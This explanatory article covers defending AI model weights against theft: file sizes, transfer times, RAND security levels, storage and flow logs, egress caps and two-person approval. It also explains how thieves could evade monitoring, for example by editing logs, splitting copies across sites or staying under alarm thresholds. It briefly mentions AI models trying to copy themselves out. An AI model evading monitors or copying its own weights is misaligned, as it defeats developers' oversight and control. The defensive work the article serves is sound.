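# Detecting the theft of large AI model weights: data volume, split copies and time to discovery

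## What are model weights, and how long does it take to copy them?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Developers keep them in ordinary computer files, and anyone who obtains those files can run the model on other hardware without the developer's consent. Security specialists call the unauthorised copying of data out of a protected system "exfiltration". Weights are an unusual target because they are so large. The largest openly published models of 2026 fill more than a terabyte (TB, a trillion bytes), so stealing a model of that size over a network means moving far more data than stealing a password or a design document. The transfer leaves traces that defenders can look for.

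A language model answers a request by turning the text into numbers and passing them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and they start out random. Training adjusts them, often over months on thousands of chips, until the outputs become useful. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. Developers save checkpoints throughout training so that a hardware fault does not destroy the work. The finished model is in effect the last checkpoint, usually without the extra data needed to resume training.

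Having the weights comes close to having the model itself, because nearly all the expensive work goes into producing them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, a thief avoids the training costs but still needs computing power to run the model, at a cost RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and knowledge of the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weight files.

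*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes a stolen weight file as an immediate, deployable capability, because the holder can run the model and retrain it for new purposes without further research. The developer can't monitor the stolen copy, enforce its usage rules or recall the file. By 2024, RAND had counted one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

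### From parameters to terabytes

A parameter is one learned number, so the size of a set of weights follows from a single multiplication:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model of one trillion parameters takes 2 TB if each parameter is stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), or 1 TB at 8 bits. Developers often train a model at 16 bits and then serve it at 8 or fewer, because this saves memory and may make the answers only slightly worse.

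A checkpoint from the middle of training is several times larger than the weights alone because it also holds the state of the optimiser, the procedure that decides how far to move each weight at each step. Optimisers in the widely used Adam family keep two running averages for every parameter. If the developer stores both averages and a master copy of the weights at 32 bits, the checkpoint takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 14 with a 16-bit working copy of the weights. For one trillion parameters, that is 12 to 14 TB. An optimiser that keeps only one average would reduce this to 8 to 10 TB. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need the extra data.

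Published file sizes agree well with the formula. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, put the files of Kimi K2, a one-trillion-parameter model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, at 958.52 GB. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Base*, the download page for a related model, is labeled 8-bit, which gives 1,000 GB by the formula. The difference could come from rounding the parameter count or from reporting the file size in binary gigabytes.

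Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as its predecessor, Kimi K2, but takes up only about 60 percent more space. In July 2026, Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) called it the largest open-weight model to date. (Open-weight means that the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.) Moonshot stores the weights in a 4-bit format, according to the model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. At half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1.4 TB, but *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 TB. The difference probably comes from the scaling factors that such formats store beside the weights, and from parts of the model kept at higher precision.

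The card also lists 896 "experts", which are blocks of weights. The model uses only 16 of them for any one token, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time. Different tokens use different experts, however, so a thief who wants the whole model has to copy all 2.8 trillion parameters.

Other large releases of 2026 fall in the same range. Mistral's Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters, like the worked example above, so its weights take up 2 TB at 16 bits and 1 TB at 8 (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro each have 1.6 trillion parameters, or 3.2 TB at 16 bits, according to AAP's *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model*. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), and its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*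 page again lists 2.8 trillion parameters.

Outsiders have to guess the size of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. RAND put GPT-4 "in the terabytes", but that estimate is weakly supported, since it goes back to a 2023 podcast interview with George Hotz, an engineer outside OpenAI. The 2 TB used below is a round working figure in line with the open models, not the measured size of any company's product.

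### How long a copy takes

Network engineers state speeds in bits per second, so the transfer time is the size in bytes, times eight, divided by the speed. The table applies this to 2 TB of weights and to a 14 TB training checkpoint. Real transfers run slower, because the table assumes the copy has the whole link to itself at full rated speed and the disks at both ends keep up.

| Speed | 2 TB of weights | 14 TB training checkpoint |
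|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | 19 minutes |
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 31 hours |
| 1 MB/s (8 Mbit/s) | 23 days | 162 days |

Links of 100 Gbit/s are ordinary in modern datacentres, and many households can buy 1 Gbit/s, so size alone is a weak barrier to copying the weights. A 100 Gbit/s link can carry 1,080 TB in a day, and a 2 TB copy is less than 0.2 percent of that. Protection therefore depends on how much bandwidth a thief can use without anyone noticing. A thief who can use a lot will finish before a person could read an alert, while one who can use only a little faces a long exposure window, the time an intruder must stay undiscovered for the copy to finish.

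RAND also works from the assumption that frontier models are large and likely to grow, which makes their theft "easier to monitor or prevent". Most secrets are too small to give the defender this advantage. A sixteen-character password takes up 16 bytes, and a page of notes on a new training method takes up perhaps 3,000. Even the slowest link in the table would carry those notes in three milliseconds, and a monitor that counts bytes would not detect them. A thief can also steal such secrets without a network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most valuable ideas in AI lack a natural "size defense" because they are compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

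*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, compares stealing 1 KB of a company's most important research secrets with stealing 2 TB of weights, each over a month. Dean says that the secrets need around a million times less bandwidth, which understates the difference, since 2 TB is two billion times as large as 1 KB.

An intruder may use a stolen password, which is a small amount of data, to reach a machine that is allowed to read the weights. Counting bytes helps detect the larger theft only once the copying starts, and it does not help against a thief who walks out with a storage drive. RAND treats physical access as a separate category of attack, with its own defences.

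### The parts of a datacentre

Whether 2 TB stands out depends on where it travels. Four parts of a datacentre matter for this.

Storage is the set of machines that hold saved files, including checkpoints. During training, the computing cluster writes new checkpoints there at intervals, and storage may hold several versions of one model at once.

Inference servers are the machines that run the finished model to answer users' requests. A server must load the weights into its chips' memory before it can answer a request. A model of this size is usually too big for one chip, so the operator spreads it over several. Each group of inference servers therefore holds a complete working copy between them.

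The internal network connects storage to the servers and the servers to one another, and it routinely carries very large transfers. In an invented example, an operator restarts 50 groups of servers, and each group loads a 2 TB model from central storage. This normal work moves 100 TB across the network, and one more copy of the weights would add 2 percent.

The outer boundary is the equipment through which the datacentre exchanges data with the internet, the company's offices and its other sites. Data that leaves through this equipment is called egress. Text answers account for little of it. At about six bytes per English word, 2 TB is equivalent to more than 300 million answers of a thousand words each. But a company may also send out bulk data, such as backups or a new model for a second datacentre, and detecting a theft would require distinguishing it from these transfers.

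RAND notes that customers expect to reach commercial models online at any hour, which limits how far a developer can isolate the machines that hold the weights. Complete isolation would solve the problem for a model that nobody outside needs to use. RAND lists five environments where weights need protection: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. A less closely guarded copy in any of these undoes the protection of the others.

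### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

How much protection model weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND's 2024 study sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the class of the same number. The levels are cumulative. The last column below lists selected measures relevant to copying weights.

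| Level and class | Operation comparable to | Time and budget | Measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1, against OC1 (amateurs) | One person with limited expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | Access control, access logs |
| SL2, against OC2 (opportunistic professionals) | One capable professional | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies across the network |
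| SL3, against OC3 (crime syndicates and insiders) | Ten experienced professionals, or an employee with access | Several months, up to $1 million | Interfaces that make copying harder, automated anomaly detection |
| SL4, against OC4 (standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions) | 100 people with state resources | A year, up to $10 million | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output rate |
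| SL5, against OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states) | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | Completely isolated network, except for production use |

An insider in OC3 has much less money and expertise than a crime syndicate but starts with legitimate access. RAND put the two in the same category because defending against either takes a similar investment.

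RAND based the levels on interviews with about thirty specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government, and on published cases of real attacks. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about SL4's limits on output rate, a form of egress cap (an enforced ceiling on how much data may leave per second or per day). RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. A level therefore describes what informed people expected a set of measures to achieve, without a measured chance of catching a thief.

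Dean's April 2025 forecast defines the target more precisely. A company meets a level for weights if it has a 95 percent chance of defeating an attacker of the matching class who tries to steal them in under two months. Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024 and thought Google might be at level 3. These are one forecaster's estimates and are now two years old. They assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading company worked with the weights in their daily research. Dean thought the main obstacle to level 3 was restricting the high-bandwidth connections that leave the datacentre.

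To copy 2 TB within the two-month limit (60 days), a thief needs to sustain about 3 Mbit/s (0.39 MB/s), or roughly 1/32,000 of the capacity of a 100 Gbit/s link. An OC4 operation that could spend its whole year copying would need about 0.5 Mbit/s, though a real one would lose part of that year to breaking in and finding the files.

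## What records does a large copy leave inside a datacentre and at its edge?

To copy weights over a network, a thief has to read the stored files, decrypt them, gather the pieces and send them out. The equipment used in each step can keep a log. But ordinary work creates most of the same entries, so the defender needs to know which are rare enough to act on.

### The stages of a copy

| Stage | Record it can leave | Ordinary work that leaves the same record |
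|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Account session: who logged in, from which machine, when | An engineer starting work |
| Reading the stored pieces | Storage reads: account, file, number of bytes | A server loading the model |
| Decrypting them | Key release: which program received the key, and when | A server loading the model |
| Gathering them | Disk use, or a program new to the machine | A backup, or a software update |
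| Sending them out | Flow records, or contact with an unfamiliar destination | A transfer to another datacentre, or a new supplier |

Developers usually split a large model across dozens or hundreds of files. Anyone copying the whole model from storage must read all of them, and a storage system that logs reads will record each one. A server reads the same files in the same way when it starts up, but a copy may involve a different account or machine. The storage log is therefore most useful if the operator also keeps a list of the machines that should load the model.

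Key-release logs are shorter and easier to check. At RAND's second security level, the developer encrypts the stored weights and keeps the keys in a key management system, a separate service that releases a key only to users or programs that prove their identity. Encrypted files are useless without the key, so a thief who copies from storage normally also needs a key release. If each group of servers requests the key once when it starts, for example, fifty restarts produce fifty entries, and an engineer can match each entry to a restart. The log does not record how much data a program decrypts afterwards, or any copy taken from the memory of a running server, which has already decrypted the weights.

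Disk use is an unreliable sign of a copy, because two extra terabytes would be obvious on a laptop but unremarkable on a storage server, and the pieces need not all sit on one machine at the same time. A program that has never run on a machine before is a better sign, provided the operator controls what runs there. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one such control, which lets only approved programs run on company devices. At level 3, RAND recommends frequently comparing security-relevant software with a read-only reference copy. Neither control helps much against an intruder who uses only programs that are already installed.

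When data moves between machines, network equipment can produce a flow record of which machines exchanged data, when and how much. Flow records cover a copy regardless of which account or program made it. The destination can matter more than the volume. If a server has only ever exchanged data with the company's own gateways, a single connection to an unknown address deserves attention, even if it carries only a few kilobytes.

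### Why internal traffic is a weak signal

Every restart sends legitimate copies of the weights across the internal network, and some operators send new copies all day. The heaviest traffic comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In many set-ups, some GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) adjust the weights while others run the current model to produce new answers. The GPUs producing answers need the updated weights after every adjustment.

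*TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that the Chinese technology company ByteDance uses for this in production. Updates typically come every few minutes to tens of minutes, and at scale each one sends terabytes of weights to thousands of GPUs. In an invented example, a 2 TB model is updated every 20 minutes on 100 groups of GPUs that each hold a full copy. The internal network then carries 14,400 TB of weights a day. One stolen copy would add 0.014 percent to the total on a monitor that counts bytes, far less than the change from a single skipped update.

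The pattern of the traffic is also little help in detecting theft. In TensorHub, a machine can fetch the weights from any other machine that already holds them, so there is no fixed set of senders. ByteDance uses some spare GPUs that the provider can take back at any moment, so machines constantly join and leave the cluster. Each new machine requests a complete copy of the model, so these requests are routine, though they would be highly suspicious in many company networks.

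These transfers can also bypass the storage log. TensorHub moves weights directly from one GPU's memory to another's, without reading a stored file. Ye and colleagues moved 40 GB this way between two eight-GPU machines in about 0.2 seconds. At that rate, 2 TB would take about ten seconds.

Other published systems are similarly fast. Moonshot AI's *Checkpoint-engine* updates the one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 across thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes a system that updates models of that size in 1.3 seconds, sending the weights from 256 training GPUs to 128 GPUs that run the model. One copy at 8 bits per parameter is 1 TB, so the combined speed must be at least 770 GB per second, about sixty times the capacity of a 100 Gbit/s link. The sending GPUs write straight into the memory of the receiving machines without involving those machines' software, so a log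 kept by that software would not record the transfer.

Internal records can still help detect or investigate a theft. In TensorHub, a machine that wants the weights must first ask a central server which other machine holds them. An operator could log these requests to list every copy made through the system. In the system that *fabric-lib* describes, a controller works out in advance which GPU will send which parameter to which destination, and a defender could compare the actual traffic with that schedule. Engineers built both systems for speed, so these security uses are inferred from the designs. They also cover only copies made through the official system. After an alarm at the boundary, storage and key-release logs also help investigators find out which model the thief took and through whose account.

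### Matching outbound traffic to requests

At the outer boundary the proportions are reversed, because text answers are so small. An inference server does one job, and the operator already logs the requests, often in order to bill for them. From those logs the operator can estimate how many bytes ought to have left and compare the estimate with what a meter on the network counted:

unexplained bytes = metered bytes − bytes for logged answers − bytes for other known jobs

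The table works through one day for one group of inference servers. All the inputs are invented.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Logged answers | 400,000 |
| Average text per answer | 4,000 bytes |
| Text in all answers | 1.6 GB |
| Text plus packaging (five times the text) | 8 GB |
| Monitoring data and software logs | 2 GB |
| **Expected total** | **10 GB** |
| **Metered total** | **31 GB** |
| **Unexplained** | **21 GB** |

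The packaging exists because a chat service usually sends an answer a few words at a time and wraps each fragment in addresses, labels and encryption data. If the unexplained amount normally varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 GB, then 21 GB is 70 standard deviations from zero, which chance can't plausibly explain. Copying out the full 2 TB at 21 GB a day would take 95 days. On the internal network in the previous example, the same 21 GB would be too small to notice among 14,400 TB.

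If the operator sets the alarm at 1 GB of unexplained data a day, a thief who stayed below that level on this one group would need more than five years to copy the weights. A thief with access to many groups could split the copying among them, so defenders also use pooled monitoring, in which they add up weak evidence across machines before deciding whether to raise an alarm.

The packaging factor is the least reliable number in the table. If a software update makes the fragments shorter and the factor rises from 5 to 5.5, the expected total grows by 0.8 GB, which uses up most of the 1 GB allowance. An operator can avoid most of this error by logging how many bytes the server sends to the network for each answer and checking that log against a meter elsewhere. Services that return images or video need this even more, because one file can be larger than thousands of text answers combined.

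An intruder who can write to the request log could invent answers to account for the extra bytes. Comparing the log with records the intruder may not control, such as those of the billing system and the gateway that admits requests, can expose invented answers because no paying customer requested them. Reconciling the log with the bytes sent also can't find data hidden inside a genuine answer, because the totals still agree. Replay verification addresses that case by rerunning logged requests on a trusted machine.

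Some datacentres legitimately send out whole models as well as answers. ByteDance does this because it runs some of its answer-producing GPUs in a different datacentre from the training GPUs. With the invented figures used above (2 TB every 20 minutes), sending one copy per update to a second site would produce 144 TB of outbound traffic a day. An extra copy would add 1.4 percent, which a single total for the whole boundary would hide. The operator would do better to meter the link between the two sites separately, allow it to reach only the second site, and check its traffic against the training log, since 72 updates should produce 72 copies. TensorHub avoids sending redundant copies over the slow links between datacentres, which also makes the expected number easier to predict.

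Few companies start with a clear account of what leaves their network. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that introducing preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth had forced it to understand how data was leaving its systems, and that this had already helped its detection and response. It did not say how much of this traffic it could explain.

### How many alarms are false

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it is nearly always right, because thefts are rare and checks are frequent. If each server is checked once a day, the expected number of false alarms per day is the number of servers times the chance that a check on a harmless server raises an alarm.

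| Servers checked daily | Error rate per check | False alarms per day | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 percent | 0.5 | about 180 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 percent | 5 | about 1,800 |
| 5,000 | 1 percent | 50 | about 18,000 |

If an analyst needs half an hour for each alarm, 50 alarms a day take 25 hours, or the full working day of three people. RAND suggests a security team of at least 24 people at level 3, or 5 percent of the organisation's staff if that is more. This one monitor's alarms would occupy an eighth of a 24-person team.

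Suppose one real theft occurs in a year. It runs through one of the 5,000 servers for ten days, and each daily check has a 90 percent chance of noticing it. With the 0.1 percent error rate, the checks produce about nine true alarms and 1,800 false ones over the year, so about one alarm in 200 is real. Analysts who are used to closing alarms as harmless may well close a real one too.

If the harmless variation follows a bell curve, raising the threshold removes almost all the false alarms with little loss of sensitivity. A threshold 3.1 standard deviations above normal gives an error rate of 0.1 percent. At 4.75 standard deviations the rate is one in a million, so 5,000 servers would produce one false alarm every 200 days. With the standard deviation of 0.3 GB used earlier, the threshold rises only from 0.93 GB to 1.43 GB a day.

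Real network traffic has more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so the true false-alarm rate at 4.75 standard deviations could be many times one in a million. Harmless events, such as a new model release or a software change, also tend to affect many servers at once, so thousands of monitors may go off on the same morning. An operator can measure the false-alarm rate by running the monitor on past traffic before relying on it, though past traffic won't include the effects of future software changes.

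Another way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alert only when two different records are unusual, for example a storage read and a flow out of the datacentre. If each record gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of checks and the errors are independent, both give one together once in a million checks. If each detects a real theft 90 percent of the time, both detect it 81 percent of the time. The errors are probably not independent, because setting up a new datacentre causes unusual reads and unusual outbound traffic on the same day. Checking alerts against a list of planned transfers would remove many of these false alarms.

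RAND's level 3 includes automated detection of sharp rises in throughput, changes in traffic patterns, long connections and large increases in the number of connections. At the stricter level 4, the developer describes a small set of well-understood kinds of communication, and anything else raises an alarm. The security team investigates, then either adds the new behaviour to the permitted set or treats it as a breach. Alarms should be frequent at first and become rarer as the set grows, although a hurried team could approve behaviour it hasn't really understood. RAND accepts that a company may be unable to apply this approach to all its systems and would have to choose the most important.

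Decoys have a much lower false-alarm rate. A developer can place a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has permission to use, so nobody has an honest reason to open it. Anthropic lists similar decoys among its monitoring measures. Decoys work only if an intruder finds them and mistakes them for the real files. Many of the experts RAND consulted thought decoys were ineffective.

### Missing logs, altered logs and encrypted traffic

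All these checks assume that the records are complete. Some gaps have innocent causes. A researcher may have copied a model to a server where nobody switched on logging. RAND's level 2 requires the developer either to prevent such untracked copies or to search the network for them regularly. A company may also delete logs too soon. If it keeps flow records for 30 days and a thief takes 60 days to copy the weights, the records from the first 30 days will be gone by the time the copy is complete.

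Network records can show the size of a large copy even when they cover only a sample of the traffic. To save space, some network equipment records only one in a thousand packets, the small units in which networks carry data. At 1,500 bytes per packet, a 2 TB copy takes 1.3 billion packets, so the sample contains about 1.3 million. That is enough to estimate the volume to within a fraction of a percent. But sampling hides brief contact with an unfamiliar destination, which may consist of only a few packets.

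Even a short logging outage can hide a theft, since a fast link can carry the whole model within three minutes. A defender should therefore treat a log that stops recording as an alarm. Byte counters on network switches provide a backup because they keep a running total. The difference between readings from before and after the outage shows how much data passed, but not where it went.

An intruder with administrator rights on a server can edit the logs stored there. The usual defence is to send each entry immediately to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change old ones. RAND includes such a "write-but-no-edit" log at level 2. At level 4, hardware enforces this restriction. Entries pass through a data diode, a device that carries data in only one direction, to a separate network with no other connections, so an intruder on the server can't access the stored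 log.

An append-only log protects the entries it has received, but it can't guarantee that they were accurate or that the server sent all of them. An independent meter, such as a switch counter managed by different staff, provides a check. If the server reports 10 GB and the switch counts 31 GB, one of them is wrong. An intruder would have to alter both records to hide the copy, which is easier if one administrator account controls both devices.

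The monitoring software also needs protection. RAND's level 3 requires two people to approve any change to sensitive code. Level 4 adds a delay, for example 24 hours, between proposing and accepting a change to the code that people and programs use to access the weights. The delay stops an intruder who controls several employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight.

Encryption prevents the network operator from inspecting outbound traffic to tell whether a 2 TB transfer contains weights or a backup. Flow records still include the transfer's size, timing and destination, and reconciliation needs only the size. For bulk transfers, the operator can compare the metered volume with the job list instead of the request log. If the backup program recorded 5 TB and the meter counted 7 TB, 2 TB need explaining. This comparison fails if a thief replaces part of the backup with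 weights and keeps the total the same, so the operator should also check that the backup arrived complete and can be restored.

Staging a theft is the most direct way to find out whether the records work. At level 4, RAND recommends placing software inside the protected system that keeps trying to contact an outside address, and having a team try to take data out by hand. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the monitoring catches at least 95 percent of attempts, a defender would need 59 independent tests with no misses, because a monitor that caught only 95 percent would pass all 59 less than 5 percent of the time. The conclusion holds only for thefts that resemble the tests.

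### Insiders and two-person approval

A thief using the account of an employee who works with the weights every day creates the same sessions, reads and key releases as that employee. If about 1,000 people have such access, as Dean assumed, the log is of little help to a defender. At level 3, RAND recommends reducing the number of people with access and restricting what each can do. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. The experts disagreed strongly about such numbers. Some thought the weights could not be secured unless the total fell to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut unnecessary or unworkable.

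RAND points out that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives the user full access to the weights, which level 3 would forbid outside an isolated network. Even a function that returns one weight at a time will return all of them if someone calls it often enough, so the access log has to track the total each account has read over a long period.

RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, approve each full copy of the weights, such as one needed to set up a new datacentre. The approval fixes the number of copies in advance, and the developer monitors and records the copying. The developer can then match logged copies to approvals instead of making an uncertain judgement about unusual behaviour. If 20 authorised people each make two copies a month, the storage log should have 40 entries to match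 40 approvals, and a forty-first entry is a breach or a serious mistake.

Anthropic has automated a similar rule for access to weights. An employee must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. A stolen password is therefore not enough on its own, and there is less activity to monitor because each account can reach the weights for fewer hours.

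How much protection a second approver adds depends on who is allowed to approve. As an invented example, suppose 20 accounts are authorised and an intruder has a 5 percent chance of taking over each, independently of the others.

| Approval rule | Chance that the intruder can meet it |
|---|---|
| Any one of the 20 accounts | 64 percent |
| Any two of the 20 accounts | 26 percent |
| One named executive plus any one of the other 19 | 3 percent |

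In this example, requiring a particular executive's signature, as RAND does for full copies, makes more difference than adding a second signature from anyone in the group. An intruder's real chances under the two-person rules would be higher than the example suggests, because someone who has taken over one account in a company is better placed to take over another.

Approval doesn't control what people do once they have access, and it fails if two employees conspire or if approvers stop reading the requests. The security standard Anthropic activated in May 2025 covers insiders who have no access to systems that handle the weights. It excludes insiders who have standing access or can request temporary access, as well as state attackers that target the company specifically. At that level, the company therefore did not undertake to stop the people most able to copy the weights, although some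 of its controls would still hinder them.

Colleagues may notice signs of theft that don't appear in the logs. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that, in almost 40 percent of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The figure covers only thieves who were caught, so it probably overstates how often colleagues notice. It still supports giving employees an easy way to report concerns, which RAND includes in its level 3.

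### Keeping a register of copies

A defender can only judge whether a machine should hold the weights with a record of which machines do. RAND treats centralising the copies as a precondition for many other measures. At its level 3, all stored copies are in a small number of centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and the public service, and researchers can't simply make another. A system like ByteDance's complicates this because its working copies are in the memory of machines that join and leave, so a register would have to update itself as they do.

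Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI *Code of Practice* (2025) formally commit to keeping this register, a secure internal list of all devices and locations that store the parameters of models whose weights are not public. These devices must raise an alert if someone copies the parameters to a device the company does not manage. Signatories must also encrypt the parameters in storage and in transit. They may decrypt them only for legitimate use and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, so a decrypted copy on any disk is a warning sign.

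The *Code of Practice* commits signatories to authorise access to the parameters only for people and software that need it, and to check these authorisations at least every six months. They must also limit the number of people who can use interfaces without special protection, but the code sets no figure comparable to RAND's 20, 50 and 100. Detection tools must cover all networks and devices, and a security team must follow up their alerts. The relevant appendix does not require append-only logs, two-person approval, or the matching of outbound traffic to requests.

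The *Code of Practice* requires signatories to plan for attackers that closely match RAND's third class, crime syndicates and insiders, but it also counts AI models that try to copy themselves out as insiders. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the choice in a report to the EU's AI Office. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one the public can already download.

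Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the commitments on stored parameters. Meta and Moonshot AI are not on the list.

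## Can a cap on outbound traffic stop a copy, or slow it enough to be found?

Logs help a defender only if someone acts on them before the copy is complete, and a fast link can transfer a whole model within minutes. An egress cap, a limit on outbound data, lengthens that time. A low enough cap in effect prevents the theft, because the model will be out of date before the thief finishes copying it. Published traffic figures suggest that a busy public service can't set its cap that low unless it compresses its answers much more than anyone has yet managed without changing the text. A delay of weeks, or of months at a single site, is more realistic. A model that only the developer's own staff use can have a much lower cap.

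A cap limits how much a thief can take even if nobody recognises the thief. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a datacentre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. This limit holds only for the connections the cap covers, and only if an intruder can't switch the cap off. A software limit on the server that holds the weights is therefore weak. A separate device at the boundary, or a cable that physically can't carry data faster than the cap, is harder to defeat.

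### How long a cap delays a copy

The shortest possible copying time follows from one division:

days needed = model size ÷ daily cap

Suppose a company needs a daily cap of 800 GB on outbound traffic to answer its customers (these figures are invented). A thief who could use the whole cap would copy 1,000 GB of weights in 1.25 days. If the company spreads its traffic evenly over ten sites, it can cap each at 80 GB a day, and a thief who has broken into one site would need 12.5 days. A thief who breaks into several sites and copies a different part of the model from each can use their combined caps.

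| Sites compromised | Combined cap per day | Days to copy 1,000 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 GB | 12.5 |
| 3 | 240 GB | 4.2 |
| 10 | 800 GB | 1.25 |

The company therefore gains the full factor of ten only if a break-in at one site doesn't give access to the others. If sites share administrators, passwords or management software, one break-in may give access to all of them.

These times assume that the thief uses the whole cap, which would leave no room for customers' answers, so the service would fail and people would notice. A thief who wanted to keep the service running could use only the spare capacity. If genuine answers take up 60 GB of the 80 GB daily cap, the thief could copy the model in 50 days using the other 20 GB a day, but matching the traffic against the request log would show that 20 GB as unexplained. The operator can't remove all the spare capacity, because demand varies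 and a cap that is too tight cuts off paying customers.

Peaks in demand create a similar problem. A site that sends 80 GB a day averages 0.93 MB/s. If peaks need three times that, a cap set only per second must allow 2.8 MB/s, and a thief who sent data at that rate all day could take 240 GB. The operator can prevent most of this excess by adding a daily total to the per-second limit. The standard method in network engineering is an allowance that refills at a steady rate and builds up to a fixed maximum when unused, which lets short bursts through but stops sustained ones.

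*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds a "one-in-one-out" rule for inference servers, under which every outgoing message must match an incoming request. A compromised server then can't start sending data on its own, so the thief also has to send requests from outside, through accounts whose owners the company can try to identify. The rule limits the number of messages but not their length, so it complements a cap on bytes and can't replace one.

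### Greenblatt's proposal

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2024) proposes basing the cap on the total data a model will output in its lifetime. It considers an attacker who has taken complete control of the inference servers. If the model's lifetime output is less data than its weights, the developer can set a lifetime limit that lets every answer through and still makes a full copy impossible.

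The estimate of lifetime output starts from the amount of training text. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling rule, a developer that wants the most capable model for its training budget uses about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Greenblatt argued that a company's best model will probably handle no more than 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as it saw in training, and that the total could well be lower, because a company expecting much heavier use would do better to spend more on training a better model. If the model handled as many tokens in use as in training, the total would be 20 tokens per parameter. If it handled 100 times as many, the total would be 2,000. At one byte per parameter and two bytes per token, those tokens would take up 40 to 4,000 times as much space as the model.

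Several things lower the figure. Most of the tokens a model handles are in prompts, which the datacentre doesn't need to send back. A model built from many "experts", such as Kimi K3, has more parameters for the same amount of computation, so there is more to steal. A service that writes several answers and keeps the best can discard the others inside the datacentre, and the model's intermediate reasoning can stay there too. Researchers who use the model heavily could work on machines next to the inference servers, behind a second cap. Compression would reduce the figure most. Greenblatt thought it plausible, though very uncertain, that text could shrink by a factor of about 100, to 0.1 bits per token.

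Greenblatt imagined a GPT-6 that writes a short, 100,000-token book for each of the world's 8 billion people. At 0.1 bits per token, the 800 trillion tokens come to 10 TB, a tenth of the 100 TB that Greenblatt guessed the model would fill. That guess now looks high, since the largest open models take up one to three terabytes. For a 2 TB model, the same books would be five times the size of the weights, so a cap that let the books out would no longer guarantee that the weights stay in.

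Greenblatt also suggested that an operator could make a slow copy less useful by regularly reshuffling a language model's internal units. The model gives the same answers after a reshuffle as long as the connections move with the units, but pieces a thief copied before and after it wouldn't fit together. With a cap of 80 GB a day and a daily reshuffle, a thief would get at most 8 percent of a 1,000 GB model in any one arrangement. An attacker with enough control might undo the shuffle before copying, but Greenblatt thought this could be hard to do unnoticed.

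Greenblatt put the chance at about 25 percent that compressing and limiting uploads could cheaply ensure that nobody extracts the weights without defeating the datacentre's physical security, and at about 60 percent that it would be a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee. These are one person's guesses after 30 to 50 hours of thought and discussion, and Greenblatt disclaimed any expertise in security. A move towards smaller models later reduced Greenblatt's confidence.

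### Lifetime output against published token volumes

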